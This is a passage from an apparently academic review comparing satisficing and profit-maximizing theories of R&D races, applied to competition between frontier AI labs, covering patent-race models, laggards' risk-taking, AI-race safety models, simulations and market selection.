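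Later models allow firms to vary their effort. In Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The outcome is less extreme in Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, where luck affects progress. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. (A laboratory test of the 1987 Harris and Vickers model, *Racing with uncertainty*, gave it only limited support.)

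Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, explains the leader's greater effort by the cost of the contest that follows if the follower draws level. Suppose that next year a lab will earn 10 if it is ahead, 6 if it is level and 2 if it is behind. Before research costs, the follower would gain 4 by drawing level and the leader would lose 4. But competition is fiercest between equals, so each lab will spend 3 on research if they are level and only 1 otherwise. After research costs, being ahead is worth 9, being level 3 and being behind 1. Staying ahead instead of becoming level is therefore worth 6 to the leader, while drawing level is worth only 2 to the follower.

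Rasmusen abandoned this paper as a draft, and its extension to longer races rests on a proof that he admits is flawed. The two-period argument does not depend on that proof, but it assumes that progress is gradual. If a follower can move from behind to ahead in one step, leader and follower make the same effort. A new frontier model can move a lab from behind to ahead on a benchmark in one step, so trailing labs may be less discouraged than a firm that has to catch up slowly.

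### Followers that work harder

Doraszelski's own model reverses the prediction. A firm's chance of success depends on both its current research and its accumulated knowledge, so a firm with a lot of knowledge may succeed even if it does little more research. The value of its position is already close to the value of the prize, and it gains little by hurrying. Doraszelski suggests thinking of knowledge as a stock of experiments still in progress. On this view, a lab with ten promising training runs under way has less need to start another than a lab with two.

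In this model the follower eventually works harder than the leader, though it may work less early on if knowledge has increasing returns, meaning that each addition raises the chance of success by more than the last. Doraszelski wanted to explain cases such as the race to sequence the human genome. After the company Celera Genomics entered in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace.

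The genome case also fits problemistic search, since a rival's announcement can make a previously acceptable schedule fall short of a firm's target. A laggard that works harder is therefore no better evidence for choosing between the patent-race and behavioral explanations than one that gives up. Doraszelski offers such examples as casual observation, and they don't show whether a firm is reacting to changed odds of winning or to a missed target.

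### Incumbents and challengers

A firm can also be ahead because it already sells a successful product. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether such an incumbent does more research than a challenger.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982) argued that a monopolist has a stronger incentive than a challenger to patent a substitute for its product, because it has more to lose. Suppose a monopoly is worth 10 and two competing firms would be worth 3 each. If a challenger patents the substitute, the monopolist loses 7 and the challenger gains only 3. The monopolist will therefore pay more for the patent, and might buy it without ever using it.

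Jennifer Reinganum found in 1983 that an incumbent does less research than a challenger when the innovation is major and its date of discovery is uncertain. According to Rasmusen's summary, the incumbent also does less research in her later model of a series of innovations. The next product is worth the same to whichever firm discovers it, but it ends the incumbent's income from the old one. If the old product earns 1 a year, discovering the next one a year earlier costs the incumbent 1 and the challenger nothing.

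The predictions differ depending on what would happen if the incumbent did not innovate. The incumbent should hurry if a rival is about to take the market anyway, but if no rival is close, delaying protects its current profits.

Patent-race models could explain why Google announced a chatbot based on LaMDA only after ChatGPT had appeared. A profit-maximizing firm might have waited because a chatbot could draw users away from its search advertising, then moved once a rival threatened to take them instead. A firm that was satisfied with its search profits until something alarmed it would have acted the same way.

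### Choosing how much outcome risk to take

When only the winner earns anything, a firm that is behind cares less about its average result than about its chance of an exceptional one. Suppose a laggard expects to finish one unit behind the leader, and the final gap between them follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution whose spread the laggard can choose.

| Laggard's bet | Expected gap at the finish | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
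|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 unit | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| Bold | 1 unit | 2 | 30.9% |
| Bold, but worse on average | 1.5 units | 2 | 22.7% |

If a laggard is one unit behind, it needs a result two standard deviations better than expected to catch up with a cautious bet, whose standard deviation is 0.5 units, but only half a standard deviation better with a bold bet, whose standard deviation is 2. It would therefore prefer the bold bet as long as that bet's average result was less than three units worse. The leader would prefer less variation, and would give up as much as 0.75 units of its lead to reduce the standard deviation from 2 to 0.5.

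A rational laggard in a patent race also gambles, so gambling when behind does not show that a lab is aspiration-driven. But if every unit of performance earned the same revenue, a lab that maximized average profit would not give up half a unit of average performance for a wider spread of results.

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) made a similar point about firms that start out equal, asking how often one organization would get the best result against several identical competitors. With only one rival, widening the spread of its possible results doesn't change its chance of winning, because very good and very bad results become more likely by the same amount. With more rivals, a wider spread helps, because coming first requires an exceptional result and a bad result is little worse than an average one when most competitors lose anyway. The figures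 below apply March's setup to labs with the same average result, where one lab doubles the standard deviation of its results.

| Number of labs | Chance of first place with the same spread | With double the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 31% |

March expected organizations with low average performance to accept an even lower average for a better chance of an exceptional result, if finishing near the top matters enough. Stronger competitors would then have to take more risk too. In his account, organizations therefore keep exploring partly by rational choice, and not only because of slow learning or staff turnover. Variability instead hurts a lab that wants to avoid finishing last.

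March's model compares competitors once, whereas Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studied a race without a fixed end and gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) let two players change the spread of their progress without changing its average. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. In an earlier version of the paper, a player's payoff rises with its lead but has upper and lower limits, so a player has little left to lose near the lower limit and little left to gain near the upper one.

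A laggard can also widen the spread of the difference between its result and the leader's by using a different method. If each lab's result has a standard deviation of 1 and both use nearly the same method, with a correlation of 0.875 between their results, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.5. A laggard one unit behind then wins 2.3% of the time. If it uses an unrelated method with the same average and spread, the standard deviation of the difference rises to 1.41 and its chance of winning rises to 24%. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that a laggard may for this reason choose a less promising path than the leader's. Distant search by a trailing lab may thus be a deliberate attempt to avoid the leader's path, even when the lab has not yet exhausted its familiar remedies.

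Effort and outcome risk can move in opposite directions. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more while the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. An optimizing lab that falls behind might therefore cut its research budget and spend what remains on an unfamiliar architecture. Looking at only its R&D spending or only its projects would give an incomplete picture of how it responded to falling behind.

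### Where the two accounts part

The predictions differ most clearly when a lab's target and its payoff give it different reasons to act. The table assumes that the aspiration-driven lab is far from its survival point and that the optimizing lab is racing for a valuable first place.

| Situation | Aspiration-driven lab | Optimizing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Too far behind to win | Keeps searching until it meets or lowers its target | Cuts its effort or quits |
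| Level with rivals, but below its own trend | Searches for a remedy | Competes as it would after any other history |
| Comfortably ahead | Searches less once it is above target | Avoids outcome risk and, in most models, works harder than the follower |
| New yardstick, same payoffs | Searches if the new yardstick puts it below target | Changes nothing |
| Just below its target instead of just above | Behaves quite differently | Behaves almost the same |

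An optimizing laggard quits when it is too far behind for a bet to be worth its cost. Suppose the earlier laggard, which can choose a standard deviation of 2, must pay 10 to bet on a prize worth 100. If it is one unit behind, its 30.9% chance of winning is worth 30.9, so an optimizer takes the bet. If it is three units behind, its 6.7% chance is worth only 6.7, so an optimizer quits. A lab focused on its target would take the bet in both cases, and more eagerly in the second.

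In practice an optimizer may have good reasons to continue. Third place in AI can still bring in billions of dollars, and a lab that announced it was quitting might lose the researchers and investors it needs for its other products. An aspiration-driven lab may also quit, either because it has lowered its target or, as the shifting-focus model predicts, because failure is close. A lab's decision to stay is therefore weak evidence about which kind of lab it is. Stronger evidence would be a lab that kept increasing its bets as its chance of winning shrank, while the rewards for second and third place stayed the same.

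If a lab's last two models each improved its score by ten points and its new model adds only four, the lab falls short of its historical aspiration, even though those four points bring it level with its rivals. An optimizer would consider the earlier gains only as evidence about the future.

A sudden slowdown can mean that a lab's current method is reaching its limits, which is a good reason to try another one. Investors who paid for rapid growth may also withdraw their support. A fairer test of whether a lab optimizes or mechanically compares itself with its past would use a slowdown with a known, temporary cause, such as a late delivery of chips. An optimizer would then have no reason to doubt its method, while a lab that makes the mechanical comparison might still start looking for a new one.

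Leaders that reduce their effort when comfortably ahead are easy to explain without satisficing. They may be protecting profits from an older product, as in Reinganum's models, or relying on experiments already in progress, as in Doraszelski's. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, both firms also reduce their effort as the gap between them grows.

Optimizing and satisficing leaders should behave differently when a follower starts to catch up. Suppose a leader scores 80 and its nearest rival improves from 60 to 75. An optimizer works harder because its lead is in danger. A satisficer that is content with any score of at least 70 is still ten points above its target and carries on as before, at least until the target adjusts. If its target is instead a five-point lead over the nearest rival, it responds at almost the same moment as the optimizer, and the test can't distinguish the two.

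The index revision that moved Kimi K3.1 Pro down five places is close to the ideal case. A lab that optimizes could still react to it if it has investors or staff to impress, because a published rank affects how much money a lab can raise and whom it can hire.

Such an optimizer should react most when it is about to raise money and least when it has just done so. An aspiration-driven lab has no reason to time its reaction this way. A performance measure that outsiders never see would distinguish the two even better, for example if managers replaced one internal test with another for administrative reasons and research priorities changed as a result. Even then, bonuses tied to the test could give individual managers a financial reason to change priorities that the lab as a whole does not have.

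Simon's satisficer, given a target score of 60, keeps searching at 59 and stops at 60. An optimizer usually values the 60th point about as much as the 59th, so its behavior changes gradually. But an optimizer can also change abruptly if rewards jump at the target, as they do for first place in a winner-take-all race and can under a funding agreement or bonus scheme. The best place to look for satisficing is therefore a target with no reward attached, such as the score of the lab's own previous model.

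The absence of a jump in risk taking at the performance target would be only weak evidence against the behavioral theory. In many versions of the theory, the response grows with the size of the shortfall, as in the studies of shipbuilders and manufacturers. A graph of risk taking against performance would then change slope at the target rather than jump. A change in slope would be very hard to detect with only a handful of frontier labs and benchmark scores that are uncertain by a point or two.

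### How AI-race models use the optimizing assumption

Nearly all formal models of the AI race assume optimizing developers. The best-known early one is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a given level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the teams' enmity.

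If the teams know each other's skill, a laggard's behavior follows from these payoffs. A laggard facing a leader with a skill advantage d and a safety level s can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader must keep its safety level at or below d/e to stay ahead, and this limit falls as its advantage shrinks. With full enmity (e = 1) and an advantage of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the advantage falls to 0.1, the laggard still loses, but the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

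Teams in this model decide only once, as do the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety to maximize its expected payoff. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed and makes a disaster more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

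*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also concludes that racing can be rational under a risk of global ruin, in a model where the winner takes almost all of the prize. Neither argument depends on a firm missing a target. A lab whose leaders publicly warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development may thus be optimizing in a bad situation. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a single decision, so no firm in their model can discover halfway through that it has fallen behind and change its plan.

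Firms do respond to each other over time in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two identical firms advance at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Advancing raises profits but also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The model's central benchmark is the point where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival was about to stop. Such a firm continues as long as the percentage gain in its profits from further development exceeds the risk of disaster. For example, it continues if another month of progress adds 3% to profits and carries a 2% risk of disaster, but stops when the risk reaches 3%. When firms can see each other stop and both know that the other is rational, competition never carries the technology beyond this point.

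If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, never stopping can become an equilibrium, and it is the only equilibrium if they have little trust in the rival's rationality. A laggard in this model is a firm that has stopped. Because stopping is irreversible, a laggard cannot catch up, and the model cannot show how a shortfall affects a firm that is still competing.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, treats followers more fully. They wrote it after several heads of AI companies endorsed slower development in September 2026. Each firm in the model can now change its speed at any time, from a pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above that threshold.

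The main result is that the risk of disaster determines which of two patterns of behavior are equilibria. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, a follower still goes at full speed, but a leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both patterns are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high.

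The firms weigh disaster only as lost profit. Suppose that a unit of progress raises a firm's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, so each gains 4% per unit when both advance together. Suppose also that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the firms start at the safety threshold and face a constant rate of disaster, keeping pace with safety gives both at least as much expected profit as racing once that rate reaches (1 − 0.5) × 4% = 2% per period. A higher rate may be needed to rule out racing, because each firm would still like to get ahead of the other.

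Followers do not become discouraged in this model, because development has no direct cost and a follower's progress adds no risk until the follower reaches the leader's level. The leader therefore pauses while the follower hurries. The behavioral theory predicts much the same for a satisfied leader and a dissatisfied follower, so telling the two explanations apart requires knowing why the leader paused. An optimizing leader should resume when safety research catches up, even if its rival has made no progress.

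*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents a model in which being second can be an advantage. Two firms choose whether to deploy an AI system now or later. The first to deploy gains a larger share of the market if its system proves safe. A firm that waits can test its system and learn from its rival's experience, since the two systems are likely to share flaws.

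In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms maximize expected profit, and competition can lead them to deploy too early or too late. Both may deploy too early in order to avoid losing market share, which the paper calls a race to the bottom. Sometimes this happens only because each firm expects the other to deploy, which the paper attributes to "fear of missing out". If testing reveals little, each may instead wait for the other to take the risk, and too few firms deploy. Neither firm starts behind, and a firm that deploys second has often chosen to do so.

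*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify such a race. In its model, three identical labs each choose a constant share of computing power to devote to capability research, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts.

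The labs in Gan's model cannot react to falling behind, because each lab's research share is fixed. The model also does not predict the speed of the race. Gan assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then calculated how strongly the prize must depend on speed for an optimizer to choose that share. A lab might instead choose the same share to keep up with rivals that do so. If the prize shrank, Gan's labs would slow down, but a lab matching its rivals would keep its pace until they slowed or it changed its target.

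## Simulated races between aspiration-driven developers

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it. Labs that follow the behavioral theory react to each other, because one lab's new result can change its rival's target. These reactions are easy to work out by hand for two labs, but not for ten with changing budgets. Garcia and Nair used simulation in *Allocation of resources in exploration and exploitation of technologies* because they could not easily solve the equations for a market with many competitors and customers.

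Simulations also let researchers run the same firm with different targets and compare the results. Observational studies cannot show how a firm would have done with a different target, as Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025) point out in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*.

### A race between two labs, run by hand

The race below is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no real lab. Lab A scores 60, lab B scores 50, and each has 6 units of spare money. Both labs follow the same steps each round:

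1. **Compare.** The lab compares its score with its target, which is its rival's latest score.
2. **Choose.** A lab that has met its target refines its current method. A lab that has missed it makes a bold bet if it can afford one, and otherwise refines.
3. **Draw the outcome.** Refinement adds 3 points for certain. The bold bet adds 15 points with probability 0.3 and loses 3 points otherwise.
4. **Update.** The lab takes its rival's new score as its next target. It earns 2 units a round, which pays for refinement, while a bold bet costs 4.

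The bold bet gains 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 points on average, less than refinement. But if both labs refine, B stays ten points behind forever. If B bets successfully while A refines, B gains 12 points on A and takes the lead. One possible run goes like this:

| Round | Lab A | Lab B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 50 | A |
| 1 | Refines: 63 | Bet succeeds: 65 | B |
| 2 | Bet fails: 60 | Refines: 68 | B |
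| 3 | Bet succeeds: 75 | Refines: 71 | A |
| 4 | Refines: 78 | Bet fails: 68 | A |

The labs leapfrog each other because each starts betting when it falls behind and stops when it gets ahead. Half the bets in this run succeeded, which was lucky. A failed bet widens the gap by 6 points, and three bets in a row use up a lab's slack, or spare money. From ten points behind, B has a 36% chance of taking the lead before its slack runs out, compared with about 80% if its slack were unlimited.

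If A starts at 80 instead, B cannot win this round, because even a successful bet would take it only to 65. B bets anyway because it is below its target. An optimizer whose only goal was to win the round would not bet, and would keep the 4 units. With A at 60, the same optimizer would have bet if winning was worth more than about 13 units, because the 4-unit bet had a 30% chance of success.

An optimizer that looked further ahead might still bet against a rival at 80. With money for three bets, it would need three successes in a row (a 2.7% chance) and would give up after the first failure. The bets would be worthwhile only if taking the lead were worth more than about 206 units.

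### When targets ratchet upward

In this race, both labs can meet their targets only if they tie. Each time one lab moves ahead, it raises the other's target, and the other's next success raises the first lab's target in turn. This escalation is stronger if each lab wants to lead by five points, because both are dissatisfied and both bet whenever they are less than five points apart.

The race can end after one change of leader if the labs set their targets differently. Suppose each lab's new target is a weighted average of its old target, its own score and its rival's score, with the earlier weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the targets start at 54 for A and 56 for B. After B's first successful bet, the scores are 63 and 65, but the new targets are only 59.1 and 59.9. Both labs are satisfied, so both refine. Their scores then rise steadily and stay above their targets, so neither lab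 bets again.

Satisficing therefore calms a race when both labs can be satisfied at once. Dixon (2000), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, studied a similar condition in an economy of many two-firm markets. One example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold back than if both compete. Each firm earns 2 if both hold back and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, it earns more than 2 and the other earns nothing.

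Each firm aims for at least the average profit in the whole economy. A firm that reaches this target keeps its strategy, while one that misses it tries another, and every alternative has some chance of being picked. If firms cooperate in some markets at some point, they eventually cooperate in nearly all of them, because only cooperation keeps both firms in a market at or above the average. A firm that stops cooperating gains only briefly, since its rival's profit collapses and the rival starts trying other strategies.

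This result fails if every firm aspires to the highest profit that any single firm has earned, because two firms in the same market cannot both earn it. It can also fail if the prize for competing alone is large. If a lone competitor earns 6 and its rival nothing, they average 3, more than the 2 that each firm earns under mutual restraint. When enough markets have a lone competitor, average profit exceeds 2 and no market has two satisfied firms.

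AI developers that all insist on first place resemble the firms in the first exception. A market that greatly rewards the leader resembles the second exception. The calm outcome is more plausible if labs aim for an average return and can share the market profitably.

### How slow aspirations sustain cooperation

Unlike Dixon's firms, which compare themselves with the whole economy, the two players in a model by Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) have aspirations that follow their own payoffs. The players are satisficers who repeatedly play the same game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. A player changes its action only after a payoff below its aspiration, and the probability of a change depends on the size of the shortfall. Random shocks occasionally shift the aspirations. If aspirations adapt slowly enough and the shocks are rare enough, both players eventually cooperate most of the time.

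In an example with two labs, each earns 2 if both release models at a moderate pace and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Both start with an aspiration level of 1.5.

1. Both labs rush and earn 1, so both are dissatisfied and may change.
2. If only one slows down, it earns nothing and soon rushes again. The other has no reason to change.
3. Sooner or later both slow down in the same round. Each earns 2 and is satisfied, so both continue.
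4. If one later rushes again, the other's payoff falls to nothing and it soon rushes too. Both then earn 1, which disappoints them, and the search resumes.

Slow adaptation matters most in the first step, because if aspirations quickly fell to 1, both labs would accept the rush as normal and never find the better outcome.

AI developers meet some of these conditions. The same few labs compete repeatedly, and a lab that is doing well probably has little reason to change its release schedule. But there are more than two labs, and the payoffs change as models improve and new customers arrive. Flagship releases are also infrequent, so the market could change completely before the labs settled into a pattern.

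The condition on aspirations is doubtful too. Luo and Shinkle found that executives' sales targets depended mainly on the previous year's sales and very little on the old target, so the targets adapted quickly. Labs also watch their rivals' results, whereas the players in the model respond only to their own. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (Vega-Redondo and Palomino, 1999) models a large population that shares an aspiration level based on a statistic such as the average payoff. Players met new opponents every period, and cooperation was only partial.

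### From one searching firm to a whole industry

*A model of adaptive organizational search* (Levinthal and March, 1981) presents an early simulation of the choice between refinement and a bold bet. The simulated organization can refine its existing technology or look for a new one, and its targets and its skill at searching change with experience. "Technology" here means any fairly stable way in which an organization operates, which for an AI lab could be a training method or the way managers allocate chips. The two kinds of search compete because, as March later noted, time spent on new alternatives slows improvement in existing skills.

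Garcia and Nair tested whether a firm has to balance exploring new products with refining existing ones. They simulated markets in which half the customers wanted novel products and half wanted improved versions of existing ones. One firm always put all its resources into either exploring or refining, while its competitors adjusted to demand. With nine competitors, a firm that only explored kept an average market share of 4.2%. A firm that only refined kept about 10%, while the best of its competitors reached about 15%. Garcia and Nair concluded that firms could survive without a balance, although they had based parts of the model on one consumer electronics manufacturer.

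Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter modeled a whole economy of satisficing firms in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. A firm in their growth model keeps its production method as long as its return on capital is at least 16%. If the return is lower, the firm looks for a similar method or considers one used by another firm, and switches only if the new method would be more profitable. Profitable firms invest and grow, so good methods spread even when few firms search. The simulated output, wages and capital broadly resembled US data for 1909 to 1949, although no firm in the model maximized profit.

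With a fixed 16% target, one firm's success does not directly raise its rivals' targets, so targets do not ratchet upward. That success can still reduce rivals' profits enough to put them below target. An AI lab whose only target was a given return on investment might ignore a rival's benchmark score until the lab began losing customers.

### Why a changing leader can help the whole field

Leapfrogging may also affect how quickly a field improves. Denrell and Fang's *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress* simulates competition without modeling aspirations. Every firm always wants to improve, and does so only by copying whichever firm currently performs best. The simulation therefore isolates the effect of learning from rivals from any effect rivals have on how hard a firm tries.

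The model has 100 firms, each making 100 choices with ten options apiece. One option per choice is right, and a firm's score is its number of right choices. Firms that choose at random score 10 on average, and the best of them usually scores about 18. In each period, every firm below the top copies each of the leader's choices with 5% probability.

Denrell and Fang then gave one firm a head start by setting its initial score at 30 instead of 20. This lowered the industry's long-run average score, even though the others had a better firm to copy. A firm with a score of 10 benefits from copying one with a score of 30, but it also replaces some of its own right choices with the leader's wrong ones. If the same firm leads for many periods, right choices that only a few weaker firms had made can disappear from the industry.

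A change of leader slows this loss by giving firms a different set of choices to copy. When Denrell and Fang added a second strong firm with a score of 28, the average returned to what it had been without the large head start. A single leader with a score of 50 also did slightly better than one with 20, because it had enough right choices to make up for what the others lost.

If something similar happens in AI, alternating leaders would preserve more research approaches than one lab with a long lead. This would benefit the field but not necessarily the leader, which may earn more if its rivals remain weak. The result disappears when copying is fast. With a copying probability of 30%, firms caught up before much variety was lost, and a better initial leader always helped. Denrell and Fang also left out independent experiments, through which labs could rediscover approaches that others had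 abandoned.

### Targets and survival points on a rugged landscape

In that simulation, each right choice adds one point regardless of the firm's other choices. But AI design choices often interact. For example, a training method may work well only with certain data. Zeijen and colleagues used a standard model of such problems, in which a firm makes a series of yes-or-no choices and the value of each depends on some of the others. Researchers compare the possible combinations to a landscape whose height is performance. On a rugged landscape, a firm can reach a local peak where any single change lowers performance, although better combinations exist elsewhere.

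The usual simulated firm accepts only improvements and stops at the first peak. Firms in *Signposts for Problemistic Search* instead have two reference points, both stated as ranks. A firm with an upper target of 0.75 and a lower limit of 0.25 wants to be in the top quarter and refuses any change that would put it in the bottom quarter. If it misses its upper target, it proceeds as follows:

1. It examines every combination that differs from its own by one choice.
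2. If any would meet the upper target, it picks one of these at random.
3. If none would, it picks at random among those above the lower limit, even if its performance falls.
4. If all are below the limit, it stays where it is.

The third step lets a firm leave a poor peak. As others improve, however, a firm needs better performance to reach either rank, so fewer combinations remain acceptable and some firms become trapped. Zeijen and colleagues interpret the decline of BlackBerry's maker, Research In Motion, this way. After the iPhone appeared, the company added a clickable screen and an app store but would not fully give up its keyboard, because it expected performance to suffer too much.

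When all firms had the same reference points, the upper target mattered most at first and the lower limit in the long run. Whole populations found the best combination if they had a very low limit and an upper target of at least about 0.4. Populations that combined high ambition with little tolerance for setbacks did worst.

The results changed when Zeijen and colleagues made firms compete. They put nine types of firm in one population of 90 and replaced five firms each period, with poor performers more likely to be replaced. Firms with an upper target of 0.75 and a lower limit of 0.25 survived best. Firms that were more tolerant of setbacks were often replaced before they could benefit from that tolerance. When only one firm was replaced per period, firms with a modest target of 0.51 and a very low limit of 0.01 did best, but only after about 500 periods.

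This suggests that a lab that can survive several disappointing models could benefit from trying designs that perform worse at first. But a simulated firm knows how each neighboring option will perform before adopting it, while a lab may find out only after an expensive training run. The lower limit represents a firm's willingness to accept poor results, not its stock of money, so the model does not test how slack affects search.

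### Does competition eliminate firms that do not maximize?

If competition removes every firm that fails to maximize profit, satisficing labs should eventually disappear. Friedman argued in 1953 that businesses whose behavior happens to match profit maximization prosper and gain resources for growth, while others lose them. Economists can then assume maximization even if no manager calculates how to achieve it. Armen Alchian had argued in 1950 that survival requires positive profits, which a firm may earn through luck or imitation.

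Winter, in his own work and with Nelson, replied that selection can favor only the rules that firms use. If no firm follows the best rule, competition cannot spread it. Selection also tests a rule only in conditions that have occurred. A pricing habit that works in a stable market may survive for years and then fail when costs change. Its survival doesn't show that the firm will act like a maximizer in new conditions, which is where economists most need a prediction.

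Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, raised another objection. They modeled a firm with uncertain earnings that goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. Keeping money in the firm protects it, but its owners also want dividends. A profit-maximizing firm therefore lets capital grow to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Because its reserves never exceed that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it.

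A more cautious firm that pays out less than it earns on average can keep building reserves, and it has some chance of surviving forever. If enough varied firms can obtain funding, almost all the survivors will eventually be firms that did not maximize. But this could take a very long time. A maximizer with a 1% chance of bankruptcy each year would still have a 37% chance of lasting a century.

The theoretical dispute remains open. In *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) found that selection favors profit-maximizing firms, but long-run behavior in their evolutionary models did not match the predictions of models that assume every firm maximizes profit.

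Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, tested selection with 336 students. Groups of four repeatedly divided a prize of 100 in proportion to what each player invested. After each round, there was a 10% chance that a new player would replace one of the four. In some sessions the new player replaced the one with the lowest payoff in that round, and in the others the new player replaced one chosen at random.

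Players who maximize their own earnings each invest 18.75 in equilibrium, while players who maximize their earnings relative to the others each invest 25. If three players invest 18.75 and the fourth raises its investment from 18.75 to 25, its net gain falls from 6.25 to 5.77. The other three players' net gains fall further, to 4.33, so the fourth is safe from replacement. Selection on relative results therefore rewards a player for giving up profit if its rivals lose more.

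After the early rounds, players under selection invested an average of 25.0, almost exactly the amount that gives the best chance of survival. Players who faced random replacement averaged 27.7. Selection thus reduced overinvestment but did not lead players to maximize profit. Duffy and colleagues also found that many players learned to invest near 25, so the change did not come only from replacing those who did badly.

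### How much selection frontier labs face

In a passage that Dutta and Radner quote, Friedman allows that a firm that does not maximize can survive, but "only by the addition of resources from outside". This exception matters for AI because frontier developers have received very large outside resources, so the survival of many of them depends most immediately on whether funders remain willing to pay.

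Funders may select for different qualities than customers do. If they support whichever lab leads a benchmark, they will favor labs that seek high relative scores, much as the experiment favored players who beat their rivals. They could instead push labs toward profit maximization if they closely examine expected returns. Funders' own limits also matter, because they too have to judge untried methods without knowing the odds.

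AI labs have also exited too rarely for departures such as those of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI to show much about which decision rules survive. Each session of the experiment, by contrast, had ten replacements among only four positions. The labs that left also differed from the survivors in their money, products and access to chips, so their departure is weak evidence of whether they satisficed.

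*Myopia of Selection* (Levinthal and Posen, 2007) examines how selection can remove the wrong organizations while they are still adapting. A lab whose promising method does not work yet may trail one whose method has little room left to improve. Selection could act faster inside labs, where managers can cancel a project or replace its leader without closing the company. But those managers would judge projects by the lab's own targets, so internal selection might reinforce satisficing.

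### What simulations cannot establish

Small changes in a simulation's assumptions can change its result. In the hand-run race, the bold bet has a 30% chance of success and is worse on average than refinement. If that chance were above one in three, the bet would be better on average, and a developer that maximized its expected score would also take it, whether ahead or behind. Nobody has measured such odds for an untried training method. The copying speed in Denrell and Fang's model and the exit rate in the model by Zeijen and colleagues matter just as much, and nobody has estimated either for frontier labs.

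Different rules can also produce the same behavior. Dutta and Radner's maximizer becomes more cautious as its capital approaches zero, much like managers who focus on survival in the shifting-focus model. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* cites a 2008 model by Denrell in which managers who learn by trial and error can appear to follow the behavioral theory of risk even if they are indifferent to risk. A simulated pattern that resembles the AI race would therefore not show which rule labs use.

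The same study shows that a high target, which usually increases exploration, can instead reduce it. Suppose one research option pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and another pays between 0 and 1, but the chooser does not know this. If the target is 1, only the first option ever succeeds, so the chooser soon learns that it is better. If the target is 0.75, both sometimes succeed, so the chooser has more reason to keep trying each. In laboratory experiments, participants with the higher target explored less, which helped them in stable conditions but slowed their recovery when the best option changed.

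Testing these models on AI labs would require records of the labs' internal targets, the projects they considered and the results they expected. None of the models described here uses such records. Without them, a researcher could probably adjust either a satisficing or an optimizing model until it reproduced the few changes in the lead seen so far.

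## Safety as a second goal

Most of the simulated firms had only one goal. A frontier lab also wants to avoid causing harm, and safety work can delay its next model. How the lab handles this conflict depends on whether it weighs the two goals against each other or compares each with a separate target.

In Cyert and March's theory, managers deal with whichever goal is in trouble, which Cyert and March called sequential attention. Because managers rarely consider conflicting goals together, the firm can keep both without ever deciding how much of one it would give up for the other. Later researchers added that when two goals are in trouble at once, managers start with the more important one, usually profit, and turn to the other after they have met the first.

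### Dividing researchers between capability and safety

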